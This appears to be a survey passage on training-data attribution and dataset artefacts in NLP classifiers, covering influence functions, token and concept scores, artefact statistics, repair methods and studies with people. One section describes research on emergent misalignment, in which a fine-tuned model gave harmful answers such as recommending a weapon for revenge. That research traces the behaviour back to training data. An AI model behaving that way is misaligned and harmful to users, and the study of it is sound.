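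Grosse and co-authors also found that influence depends heavily on word order. A training text had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. The same words in the opposite order could have almost no influence, so a word's high score depends on the order of the text as well as on the word itself.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They make many small random changes to the trained parameters, in a way that favours parameters with a low training loss, and record how the losses on individual tokens change. If the losses on two tokens rise and fall together, learning one should help with the other. The influence of token $s$ in training text $i$ on token $s'$ in query $j$ is

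$$-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_{i,s}(\theta),\, \ell_{j,s'}(\theta)\big).$$

In the language model Pythia-2.8B, the closest links were often between words with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", or "objectives" and "goals". The method computes the scores for all pairs of tokens at once, whereas EK-FAC would need a separate pass for each token. On the largest models tested, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of texts.

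These examples are plausible, but they do not show that training on "elle" changed how the model handles "She". The retraining tests covered only whole examples. On images, the Bayesian method predicted the retraining results about as well as EK-FAC, but it did worse on a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling the parameters. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to choose some of the settings that define what the score measures.

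The calculation can also be reversed. The influence formula is symmetric in the two gradients, so training on the test text should affect the loss on a training text in the same way as training on that training text affects the loss on the test text. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) take a text generated by the model and make two copies of the model. Ten training steps make the text more likely in one copy and less likely in the other. A training token's score is the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under the two copies.

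In one example, a small model trained on Wikipedia summaries wrote that ancient Rome was "centered on the city of Rome". The top-ranked training passage contained this phrase, and the token scores highlighted it, though a text search would also have found it. For four texts generated by a model trained on books, Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the model without the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages. The loss on the generated texts rose more than when they removed passages chosen by other methods. This supports the ranking of passages, but they say they have not verified the token scores. Because the scores are absolute values, they also don't show whether a token made the generated text more or less likely.

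### Evidence lost in the document average

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used token scores to find out why document rankings fail. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning a certain value. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents stating it, so the researchers knew which documents an attribution method should rank first. They measured recall, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appeared among the $N$ highest-ranked.

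Attribution became harder with more documents per function. As the number rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors, documents that imitated the query's wording but described an irrelevant function, reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25, a search method that only matches words, did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

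The token scores pointed to two causes. Only a few tokens in each document carried the fact, and averaging over the whole document buried them. In addition, the training loss gave these tokens little weight. If the model assigns the probability $p$ to the correct token, then

$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log p\big] = (1 - p)\,\nabla_\theta\Big[-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\Big].$$

The left side is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and the bracket on the right is the negative log-odds. When a model has learned a fact so well that $p = 0.99$, the cross-entropy gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, so the token that states the fact contributes almost nothing to the score.

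Yu and colleagues therefore switched to log-odds gradients and averaged only the highest token scores in each document. For a plain gradient dot product, with distractors and 50 documents for each of 50 functions, the recall was:

| Tokens included | Cross-entropy gradients | Log-odds gradients |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. This is good evidence that the token scores contain information that document scores lose. It is less clear that the new scores measure influence. Influence functions estimate the effect of deleting a document, which may be zero if 50 documents state the same fact. A score near zero would then be correct, but the benchmark measures whether a method finds the documents that state the fact.

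A retraining test on another benchmark answers part of this objection. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered factual accuracy by 8% when TRAK used the usual gradients and by 40% when it used log-odds gradients. A likely reason is that a learned example has a small gradient at the end of training, even though its gradient may have been large while the model was learning from it. The choice of tokens mattered much less here, as using only the top 10 changed the results by at most six points in either direction.

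Ratings in film reviews are redundant, much as these facts are. The log-odds gradient would also correct the reversed sign in the one-number classifier. It removes the factor $1 - p$, so the review's influence becomes proportional to $h$, which rises from 1 to 3 when the rating is present. Nobody seems to have tested this on text classifiers.

### Concepts in place of tokens

Token scores are of limited use when the pattern does not lie in particular words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the test loss with the strength of a concept inside the network. They represent the concept by a direction $v$ in a hidden layer, and measure its strength for an input by the dot product of $v$ with the layer's activations $a_\ell(x)$. The influence of a training example on the concept is then

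$$\nabla_\theta\big[v \cdot a_\ell(x_{\text{test}})\big]^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The researchers tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated questions. Half of each training set was harmless and half was harmful or wrong. They ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, removed the top ones and trained again. Judged by another language model, the retrained model's answers became less evil than when they removed examples chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a worse model than training on the whole set.

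To see what the influential examples had in common, the researchers grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. One model had answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, with asides about identity checks and privacy law. For this answer, ordinary influence functions gave high ranks to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while concept influence gave them to groups about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression. The second list looks better partly because the researchers had chosen evil as the concept to look for. Retraining without the top groups is a stronger test, and removing those chosen by concept influence had the larger effect.

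A much faster method ranks each training example by the dot product of its activations with $v$, without computing gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while the full method took about 1,170 seconds. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were faulty solutions to school mathematics problems.

Someone searching for artefacts could define a direction for word overlap and look for the training pairs that strengthen it, but only if they already suspected word overlap. Adebayo and colleagues found the same limit in TCAV, which detected planted tags only when the user tested for tags. The autoencoder's groups can be used without a prior suspicion, so they may be more promising for finding unknown artefacts.

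### Errors from both component methods

A TFA heat-map can be wrong because the influence method retrieved the wrong training example, or because the feature method highlighted the wrong token in the right example. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that TFA inherits the known problems of both methods.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions perform poorly on a range of tasks. It attributes this to approximation errors, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and changes in parameters that do not correspond to changes in behaviour. It suggests that earlier successes owed more to the choice of case studies than to accurate calculation. A further problem for TFA on text is that Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed their gradient-based influence scores from BERT's last layer alone. In the language models that Grosse and co-authors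 studied, influence was spread about evenly over the layers, and the middle layers captured the more abstract patterns. If BERT is similar, last-layer scores could miss much of the influence.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the entries of each token's gradient to keep its sign, but this did badly in Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT. The same weakness may affect TFA, where the sign is even harder to interpret. TFA also tends to be noisy because it takes the gradient of a quantity already built from gradients. Bacha and George smoothed their maps to reduce this noise, but they are unsure whether it comes from the method or reflects something the network has learned.

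The last step of the procedure protects against many of these errors. If changing "8/10" in validation reviews reverses the predictions, the classifier relies on ratings, even if the heat-map that prompted the test was unreliable. But this does not show that the classifier learned to do so from the highlighted training reviews. Checking that would require removing the ratings from those reviews, retraining with a few random seeds, and seeing whether the new classifiers still respond to a rating.

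## Case studies: artefacts found in text datasets

Researchers can often find artefacts before computing any attribution scores, by testing whether part of the input predicts the label better than it should. In natural language inference, the label describes how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained such a classifier in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. On SNLI, a dataset whose premises are mostly photo captions, it labelled 67.0% of test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two MNLI test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

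The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses introduced the clues. For each premise, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. To write true sentences, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write uncertain ones, they added a purpose or a detail. To write false ones, they used negation or said that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The sample premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the sample true hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors". Both "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most closely tied to entailment in SNLI.

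Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference networks scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that such networks rely heavily on artefacts. The gap supports this, but the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard examples by construction, so a network that gets 72.7% of them right must be using the premise a good deal. Some examples may be hard for other reasons, such as doubtful labels.

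Replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove the artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on inference data written by language models. Classifiers trained on such data did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models' outputs may share patterns that differ from those in SNLI. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) applies the same idea to a widely used fake-news dataset, with classifiers given only an article's metadata or trained on only a small sample.

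### Ranking words by their link to a label

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word $w$ and a label $c$ occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log\frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log\frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}.$$

The five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI included "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. None of the five appeared in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier's 67% accuracy must come from many small clues.

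A word that occurs only once always has $p(c \mid w) = 1$ for its label, so raw PMI puts such words at the top of the list. Gururangan and colleagues reduced this effect by adding 100 to every count. Gardner and colleagues replaced the ranking with a significance test. Suppose a word occurs $n$ times, and a share $\hat p$ of those occurrences have a given label. If the word carried no information, the expected share would be $p_0$, which is one third for SNLI's three labels. The test statistic is

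$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}.$$

Two made-up words show how the rankings can differ:

| Word | Occurrences | Share labelled "contradiction" | PMI | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90% | 0.99 | 3.8 |
| B | 10,000 | 40% | 0.18 | 14.1 |

PMI ranks word A first, whereas the $z$-statistic ranks word B first. Gardner and colleagues corrected for testing 28,000 words, which raises the threshold for $z$ to about 5, so word A would not count as an artefact. They still found a very large number of artefacts in SNLI. The two strongest for the neutral label were "for" and "to", and the strongest for entailment was "there".

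They also modelled how such correlations arise. Suppose that people collecting film reviews discard a negative review containing "amazing" with probability $r$, and that the word would otherwise be uninformative. The share of positive reviews among the remaining ones with this word is then $1/(2 - r)$. For $r = 0.2$ this is 55.6%, however many reviews they collect, but $z$ is about 1.1 with 100 occurrences of the word and 11.1 with 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it, and a long list of significant words may reflect the size of a dataset as much as the severity of its artefacts.

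### When is a correlation spurious?

Gardner and colleagues regard every informative single word as an artefact. Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this treats very different correlations alike. If most people who review pizza like it, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive sentiment in sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the sentiment the same, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. In causal inference terms, the label is counterfactually invariant to "pizza" but not to "amazing".

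Eisenstein built a small grammar to separate the two ideas. In one version, reviews are about either pizza or sushi, and a number $\alpha$ controls how strongly reviewers favour pizza. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is $(1 + \alpha)/2$, so with $\alpha = 0.4$ it is 70%. The word "pizza" then helps predict the label, although replacing it never changes the label. Such a correlation is fragile, because $\alpha$ could easily be negative among other reviewers. A correlation with "delicious" would break down only if the word changed meaning or people began to use it differently, for instance mostly in phrases like "not delicious".

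A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Imagine a dataset in which the phrases "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative examples, so the $z$-test shows no association, but changing any one word reverses the sentiment. Such balance is very unlikely in real text, where nearly every word will be at least slightly informative about the label. Eisenstein concludes that people can use statistics to find candidates, but need knowledge of the task to decide which ones are spurious. For example, they may know that the identity of the actors should not affect whether a film review is positive.

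Even knowing what causes the label does not settle every case. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that the true label depends on many features that people call spurious. Negation is a likely example. A model should take "not" into account without predicting contradiction merely because the word appears, so neither uninformativeness nor invariance is the right goal.

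Ratings in film reviews are a similar case. Changing "8/10" to "3/10" may well change a reader's mind about the reviewer's verdict, so the label may depend on the rating. The rating counts as an artefact only under Pezeshkpour and colleagues' narrow view of the task.

### From correlations to the model's behaviour

None of these statistics involve a trained model, so they cannot show whether a model uses the words they flag. Gardner and colleagues tested this by giving inference models a single word as the premise with an empty hypothesis, then the same word as the hypothesis with an empty premise. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the associated label a higher probability for the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The model had therefore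 learned something from these correlations, but a word that shifts the prediction on its own may have little effect in a full sentence.

Attribution scores computed on real inputs revealed suspicious words early on. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, found weight on "charles" in a yes/no question. They didn't replace the name to see whether the prediction changed, so an artefact is plausible but unconfirmed. In the same paper, they investigated a chemistry network that gave several atoms in a molecule identical scores despite their different neighbours. They found that the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms and their bonds, which explained the scores.

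In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied integrated gradients to three question-answering networks, using an empty question as the baseline. One network answered questions about photographs with 61.1% accuracy. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very", but most of the words in the question had low attribution scores. The network still answered "very" when the researchers replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical".

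They then deleted every word from the questions except those that most often had the highest scores. With "color" as the only remaining word, the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. Much of this came from guessing a likely answer from the photograph, since the network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with no question at all.

Adding meaningless phrases to the questions is a better test of the scores, because it included a comparison with other phrases:

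| Phrase added before the question | Attribution scores of its words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | High | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High | 31.7% |
| "tell me" | Low | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | Low | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | Low | 49.8% |

The phrases with high-scoring words are also mostly longer, which may explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it.

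The second network answered questions about tables, and the researchers found an artefact in the data. For "which nation earned the most gold medals", the network selected the first row, which was right because the table happened to list nations in order of their gold medals. On tables altered to expose such shortcuts, its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

The third network answered questions about passages. The researchers used its attribution scores to predict when adding a misleading sentence to the passage would fool it. They examined 1,000 such attacks. When the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest. The scores therefore provided some information about how the network would behave on new inputs, but far too little to predict individual cases.

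### Word overlap among influential examples

Word overlap is harder to find with scores for single words. The standard test for it is HANS, a set of inference examples that McCoy and colleagues built around three unreliable rules. Besides the word-overlap rule, a model might assume that a premise implies any unbroken sequence of its words, but "The lawyer near the judge laughed" does not imply "The judge laughed". It might also assume that a premise implies any complete clause inside it, but "If the judge resigned, the actor left" does not imply "The judge resigned". In every HANS example, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, but it entails the hypothesis in half of them.

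Han and colleagues looked for word overlap between premise and hypothesis in the training examples that most influenced a BERT classifier's predictions on HANS. They trained the classifier on 10,000 MNLI examples with two labels, entailment and non-entailment. To check first that the influence scores were meaningful, they removed the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction and retrained the model. This lowered its confidence in the prediction by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

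For the test premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager", one of the most supportive training pairs was "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price". The two pairs are unrelated in meaning, but both repeat words in a different order.

To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a parabola to the amount of overlap in each training pair as a function of its influence. A positive quadratic coefficient means that both strongly supporting and strongly opposing pairs have more overlap than pairs with little influence. They did the same for negation. The average coefficients, in thousandths, were:

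| Test examples | Overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, model predicts entailment | 3.28 | – |
| HANS, model predicts non-entailment | 3.30 | – |
| Ordinary MNLI examples | 0.65 | – |
| HANS, true entailments | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same entailments with "not" added to the hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Han and colleagues interpret the first two rows as evidence that the model is sensitive to overlap even when it does not predict entailment, and the last two as evidence that overlap and negation compete. But influence scores tend to be higher for training examples that the model represents similarly to the test example. A HANS pair has complete overlap, so overlapping training pairs may score highly because they resemble it, whether or not overlap determines the prediction. Adding "not" could likewise raise the scores of training pairs that contain a negation. Han and colleagues acknowledge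 that finding an artefact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model exploited it.

They also had to suspect overlap before they could measure it, a limitation that training-feature attribution (TFA) is meant to remove.

### Training-feature attribution on four datasets

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested TFA with BERT classifiers on two datasets with known artefacts and two where they looked for new ones. The known artefacts were the ratings in IMDB and word overlap in MNLI.

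The IMDB experiment used 5,000 training reviews and 100 test reviews that each contained a rating. The measure was how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the five highest-ranked tokens. Feature attribution ranked the tokens in the test review. TFA took its tokens from the most and least influential training reviews, using token counts in the gradient-based forms and the discriminator in the forms with logistic regression.

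For word overlap, they trained on 10,000 MNLI examples and used HANS examples that the model had wrongly labelled as entailment. They checked whether the top token in an influential training pair appeared in both its premise and its hypothesis. The success rates were:

| Method | IMDB ratings | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient | 64% | – |
| Integrated gradients | 78% | – |
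| RelatIF alone | 0% | 32.0% |
| RelatIF + gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
| RelatIF + integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| RelatIF + logistic regression | 48% | – |
| Similarity + gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
| Similarity + integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Similarity + logistic regression | 99% | – |

RelatIF is the normalised form of influence functions, and similarity is measured by the distance between the model's representations of two texts. No variant was best at both tasks, so someone facing an unknown artefact would not know which to trust. Similarity with integrated gradients did best on word overlap but found ratings less often than ordinary integrated gradients. RelatIF with gradients was almost perfect on ratings but only six points better than RelatIF alone on overlap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues still chose RelatIF with gradients, along with ordinary integrated gradients, for the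 other two datasets.

The ratings were also easier to find than the table may suggest. A token that ranks in the top five for 78 of 100 reviews would be hard to miss, so ordinary integrated gradients would probably have been enough. Even PMI, which needs no model, had a number among its top five words for the whole training set. Pezeshkpour and colleagues record this one word in five as 20%, and acknowledge that the figure is not comparable with the others. The $z$-test had no number in its top five but had ratings in its top ten. Both statistics used only the training data, whereas the attribution methods had the advantage of a test set in which every review contained the artefact.

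The overlap result has different weaknesses. A shared "the" counts as a success just as a shared "oak" does, although only "oak" would make a reader think of word overlap. The table also has no result for similarity without token scores. If similarity retrieves training pairs with a lot of overlap, even a random token from them would often appear in both sentences, so the high figures for similarity don't show how much the token scores contributed.

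### Suspicious words in hate-speech detection

Earlier work had found that hate-speech detectors tend to rate posts in African-American Vernacular English as more toxic. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for a cause in a dataset of about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. They trained a classifier on 5,000 of these tweets and examined its errors, ignoring words from a list of known hate terms.

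Reading the most influential tweets revealed nothing unusual to them. Feature attribution flagged the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". TFA flagged "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". They then replaced each suspect with BERT's mask token and counted how often the prediction changed:

| Masked token | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| "white" | 33.3% |
| "you" | 13.6% |
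| "the" | 12.7% |
| "is" | 12.5% |
| Full stop | 12.1% |
| Colon | 11.1% |
| "@" | 10.5% |
| "!" | 7.6% |
| "&" | 7.1% |
| "trash" | 5.0% |
| A random token | 1.8% |

All the suspected tokens clearly mattered more than a random token, but they may not all be artefacts. "White trash" is an insult, so a classifier that responds to "white" in that phrase may be detecting a real sign of offence. "You" often marks a tweet as an attack on somebody, which is relevant to whether the tweet is offensive. The punctuation marks are more convincing artefacts, because an exclamation mark is not in itself a sign of hate. However, the flips don't show which way the prediction changed, so masking "!" may have made some tweets look more toxic.

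The study also did not connect these tokens to the bias against African-American Vernacular English that it started from, so the classifier's reliance on punctuation has to be treated as a separate fault. Connecting the two would require showing that the tokens are more common in tweets in that dialect, or that the bias shrinks when they are masked.

### Question structure in BoolQ

BoolQ is a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues read the training examples that most influenced the model's mistakes, they noticed that the questions in these examples often had the same form as the test question. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training question was "Is thai basil the same as sweet basil?" For test questions containing "same", they trained a logistic regression to separate the ten most influential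 training examples from the ten least influential. In half the cases, "same" was among the ten words with the highest weights.

They then reworded the test questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" in two ways. Changing them to "Is X and Y the same?" should have left every prediction alone, but 10% flipped. Changing them to "Is X different from Y?" should have flipped every prediction, but only 23% did. In the terms of *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the first is an invariance test and the second, where a small change should reverse the prediction, is a sensitivity test.

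Pezeshkpour and colleagues take these results as a sign that the model uses the structure of the question without tracking its meaning. The second result is strong evidence that it often fails to track the meaning. But if the model relied heavily on the exact form of the question, its answers should have changed more often when the form changed. Most answers stayed the same in both tests, which looks more like a model that makes too little use of the question, as Mudrakarta and colleagues had found in other networks.

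Pezeshkpour and colleagues also note that the structure does not correlate with a particular label in the training data. It is therefore not an artefact by their own definition, which requires such a correlation. They found a real fault by examining the influential examples, but it was not the kind TFA was designed to find.

The paper's summary lists every artefact in the four datasets as detectable by TFA, but also by one of its components. Feature attribution could find the ratings and the suspicious tokens in tweets, and instance attribution could find the word overlap and the question structure. TFA therefore revealed no artefact that was beyond both older methods, but it covers both kinds of artefact and can shorten the work of reading influential examples.

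### Searching without attribution scores

Ravuru and Srivastava find artefacts without heat-maps or influence scores. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The researchers keep a pattern if its correlation with a label in one part of the data also holds in another. They then look at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier predicts that label unusually often on these examples, they apply their rewriting test.

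Because the patterns are programs, they can describe single words and also relations between two sentences, such as word overlap. On MNLI, the procedure rediscovered both the overlap and negation artefacts without anyone naming them in advance. However, word overlap is a well-known artefact, so the language model's training data may have described it.

Ravuru and Srivastava also criticise Wang and co-authors' 2022 automatic method, which compares attribution scores across datasets. The comparison works only if at least one dataset lacks the artefact. Datasets that crowd workers wrote under similar instructions often share artefacts, so a dataset without the artefact may not exist.

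### Repairing the data or the model

Deleting the examples that contain an artefact can create new artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. They suggest balancing artefacts across labels instead.

Another approach is to edit examples by hand and label them again. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong independence assumptions, this removes a word's correlation with the label if edits reverse the label half of the time. Suppose 60% of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and an edit elsewhere in the review reverses the label with probability $s$. The positive share among the edited reviews is then

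$$0.6(1 - s) + 0.4s,$$

which is 50% when $s = \tfrac12$ but 40% when every edit reverses the label. In one set of edited BoolQ questions, edits reversed the label a little under half of the time for a typical word, and almost all the artefacts disappeared. In edited IMDB reviews, where every edit reversed the label, the edited texts had about as many artefacts as the originals. In this simple model, however, combining equal numbers of original and edited reviews would also give a balanced dataset.

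Another approach is to change how the model learns instead of changing the data. Product-of-experts training gives less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model already answers confidently. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), removing this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points. However, SNLI is a poor test of the method's benefit because its test set contains the same artefacts as its training set.

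Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, use influence scores themselves for the repair. Suppose a classifier should tell short sentences from long ones, but most short sentences in the training data start with "Negative." and most long ones with "Positive." Two long training sentences should then have about the same influence on a long test sentence, whatever their prefixes. The researchers pick a sentence $z$, a group $A$ of $k$ training sentences with the same label and prefix, and a group $B$ of $k$ sentences with the same label but the other prefix. They then train the model to reduce

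$$J = \left(\frac1k\sum_{a \in A} \mathcal{I}(a, z) - \frac1k\sum_{b \in B} \mathcal{I}(b, z)\right)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the gradient cosine. Training alternates between this loss and the ordinary one. They also tried a cheaper version that uses only the last layer, where the score becomes the cosine between two representations.

The other task was to tell whether the main verb of a sentence ends in "-ing", in data where the position of "the" and "a" nearly always gave away the answer. On test sets where the artefact was much less reliable, the average accuracies over five runs were:

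| Training method | Sentence length | Verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Last-layer version | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, artefact removed from the data | 85.0% | – |

Adversarial training penalises the model for encoding the artefact in its representations. Influence tuning did better on both tasks but did not fully remove the effect of the prefixes. The last-layer version's success suggests that the benefit may come from making the two groups' representations more alike, so it does not show that influence scores are accurate.

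The method also requires knowing which training examples contain the artefact, so it can be used only after the artefact has been found. With labels for 5–20% of the examples, influence tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning. Han and Tsvetkov report that it beat the other methods too, but with labels for 5% it was slightly worse on both tasks than adversarial training with full labels. These averages exclude runs that failed to learn the training set, which were up to two in five. Once the artefact is labelled, one could also simply rebalance the data, which Han and Tsvetkov did not try.

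Ravuru and Srivastava tried a form of rebalancing. Their programs mark artefacts automatically, so they could divide the examples under each label into groups with and without each pattern. They then drew equal numbers from each group and retrained only the last layer. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 percentage points. On a dataset of online comments, it matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of an earlier version that used hand-labelled demographic groups. Rebalancing did not help in sentiment analysis, where their tests had found correlations that the models did not use.

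## Studies with people: do attributions help someone find the fault?

In most of the case studies, the researchers who chose the attribution method also interpreted its scores, and they often knew which artefact to expect. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore tested whether other people could find unfamiliar artefacts. Their participants were nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning, all from the researchers' own institutions and experienced with similar models.

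### Nine students and three inserted artefacts

The researchers altered IMDB reviews so that certain words effectively gave away the label in the training data. They used three kinds of artefact:

- **Adjectives.** They inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "bizarre", into positive reviews.
- **First names.** They replaced names in positive reviews with one of six common ones, such as "Emma" or "Jacob".
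- **Pronouns.** They kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and changed the rest to "they", "them" or "their".

In the test reviews, these words appeared with both labels, so a classifier that relied on them would make mistakes.

Each student completed three tasks, each with a different artefact and a different attribution method, paired at random. A task consisted of ten misclassified reviews with explanations. The student had to name the most likely artefacts and the label that went with each, and could test ideas by giving the classifier new texts. The averages were:

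| Explanation | Artefact identified | Correct label for the artefact | Calls to the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews (RelatIF) | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution (RelatIF with gradients) | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Influential reviews without token scores were almost useless. The nine students given them found an average of 3.7% of the artefact words, the same average as if one student had found a third of the words and the other eight had found none. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that most students gave up early on this task, which supports their view that it is hard to guess why a long review was influential.

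The advantage of training-feature attribution (TFA) over integrated gradients is much less certain. The two averages equal about 4.2 and 2.8 complete successes among nine people, so one or two students could account for the whole difference. The random pairing may also have given one method an easier set of artefacts, and students could learn from one task what sort of word to look for in the next. Some may have recognised TFA as their colleagues' new method and tried harder with it.

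Students using TFA also queried the classifier 29% more often than those using integrated gradients, and spent 23% longer on the task. Their accuracy was 49% higher, so the extra queries would not explain the whole gain if every query were equally useful. But a promising highlight gives people something to test, so the extra queries may be a benefit of TFA. A fixed limit on queries would have helped separate the effect of the highlights from that of the extra queries. The study also had no group that could query the classifier without seeing any explanation, so it cannot show how much the students would have found by experimenting alone.

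The three methods ranked in the same order as in the automatic test on film ratings. With token scores, the students' success rates were well below those in the automatic test, but their task was harder because they had to find six adjectives, whereas the automatic test required only one number among five tokens. If each of the ten reviews contained one of the six adjectives at random, a student would see about five of them on average, so even perfect heat-maps of the test reviews would usually miss at least one. TFA can find the missing adjective in the training reviews.

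### Editing reviews to change a prediction

A larger study, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), did include a group without explanations. The researchers recruited 173 crowd workers, about 25 for each of seven groups, to study classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are about 60% accurate at this task, compared with 89.8% for the BERT classifier, so the workers were unlikely to know in advance which words mattered.

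Each worker saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. They first guessed the classifier's prediction, then had up to three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident, without changing the experience the guest described. The prediction and confidence updated as they edited. Highlights appeared only on the training reviews, and the control group never saw any. Workers averaged 7.5 edits per review, so even the control group could learn a lot by experimenting.

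Two BERT groups saw local explanations, from LIME or integrated gradients. Two others saw explanations from a simple linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 additional hotel reviews. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One of these groups saw words highlighted by their weights in the linear model, while the other also saw a list of the 20 strongest words for each class. The results for BERT were:

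| Explanation during training | Predictions flipped, training | Predictions flipped, test | Drop in confidence, training | Drop in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Linear model's highlights | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| Linear model's highlights and word list | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

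Integrated gradients helped workers while the highlights were visible, but these workers did no better than the control group once the highlights disappeared. Workers who had seen the word list still benefited in the test phase, where they flipped 31.6% of predictions, two and a half times as many as the control group. Arora and colleagues say the linear model's highlights alone also helped in the test phase, but the evidence for this is weaker because the difference from the control group was significant only at the 10% level.

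None of the explanations helped the workers guess what the classifier would predict. Workers in every group guessed right only 53–61% of the time. People can apparently learn a few words that shift a prediction without being able to tell how all the words in a review combine.

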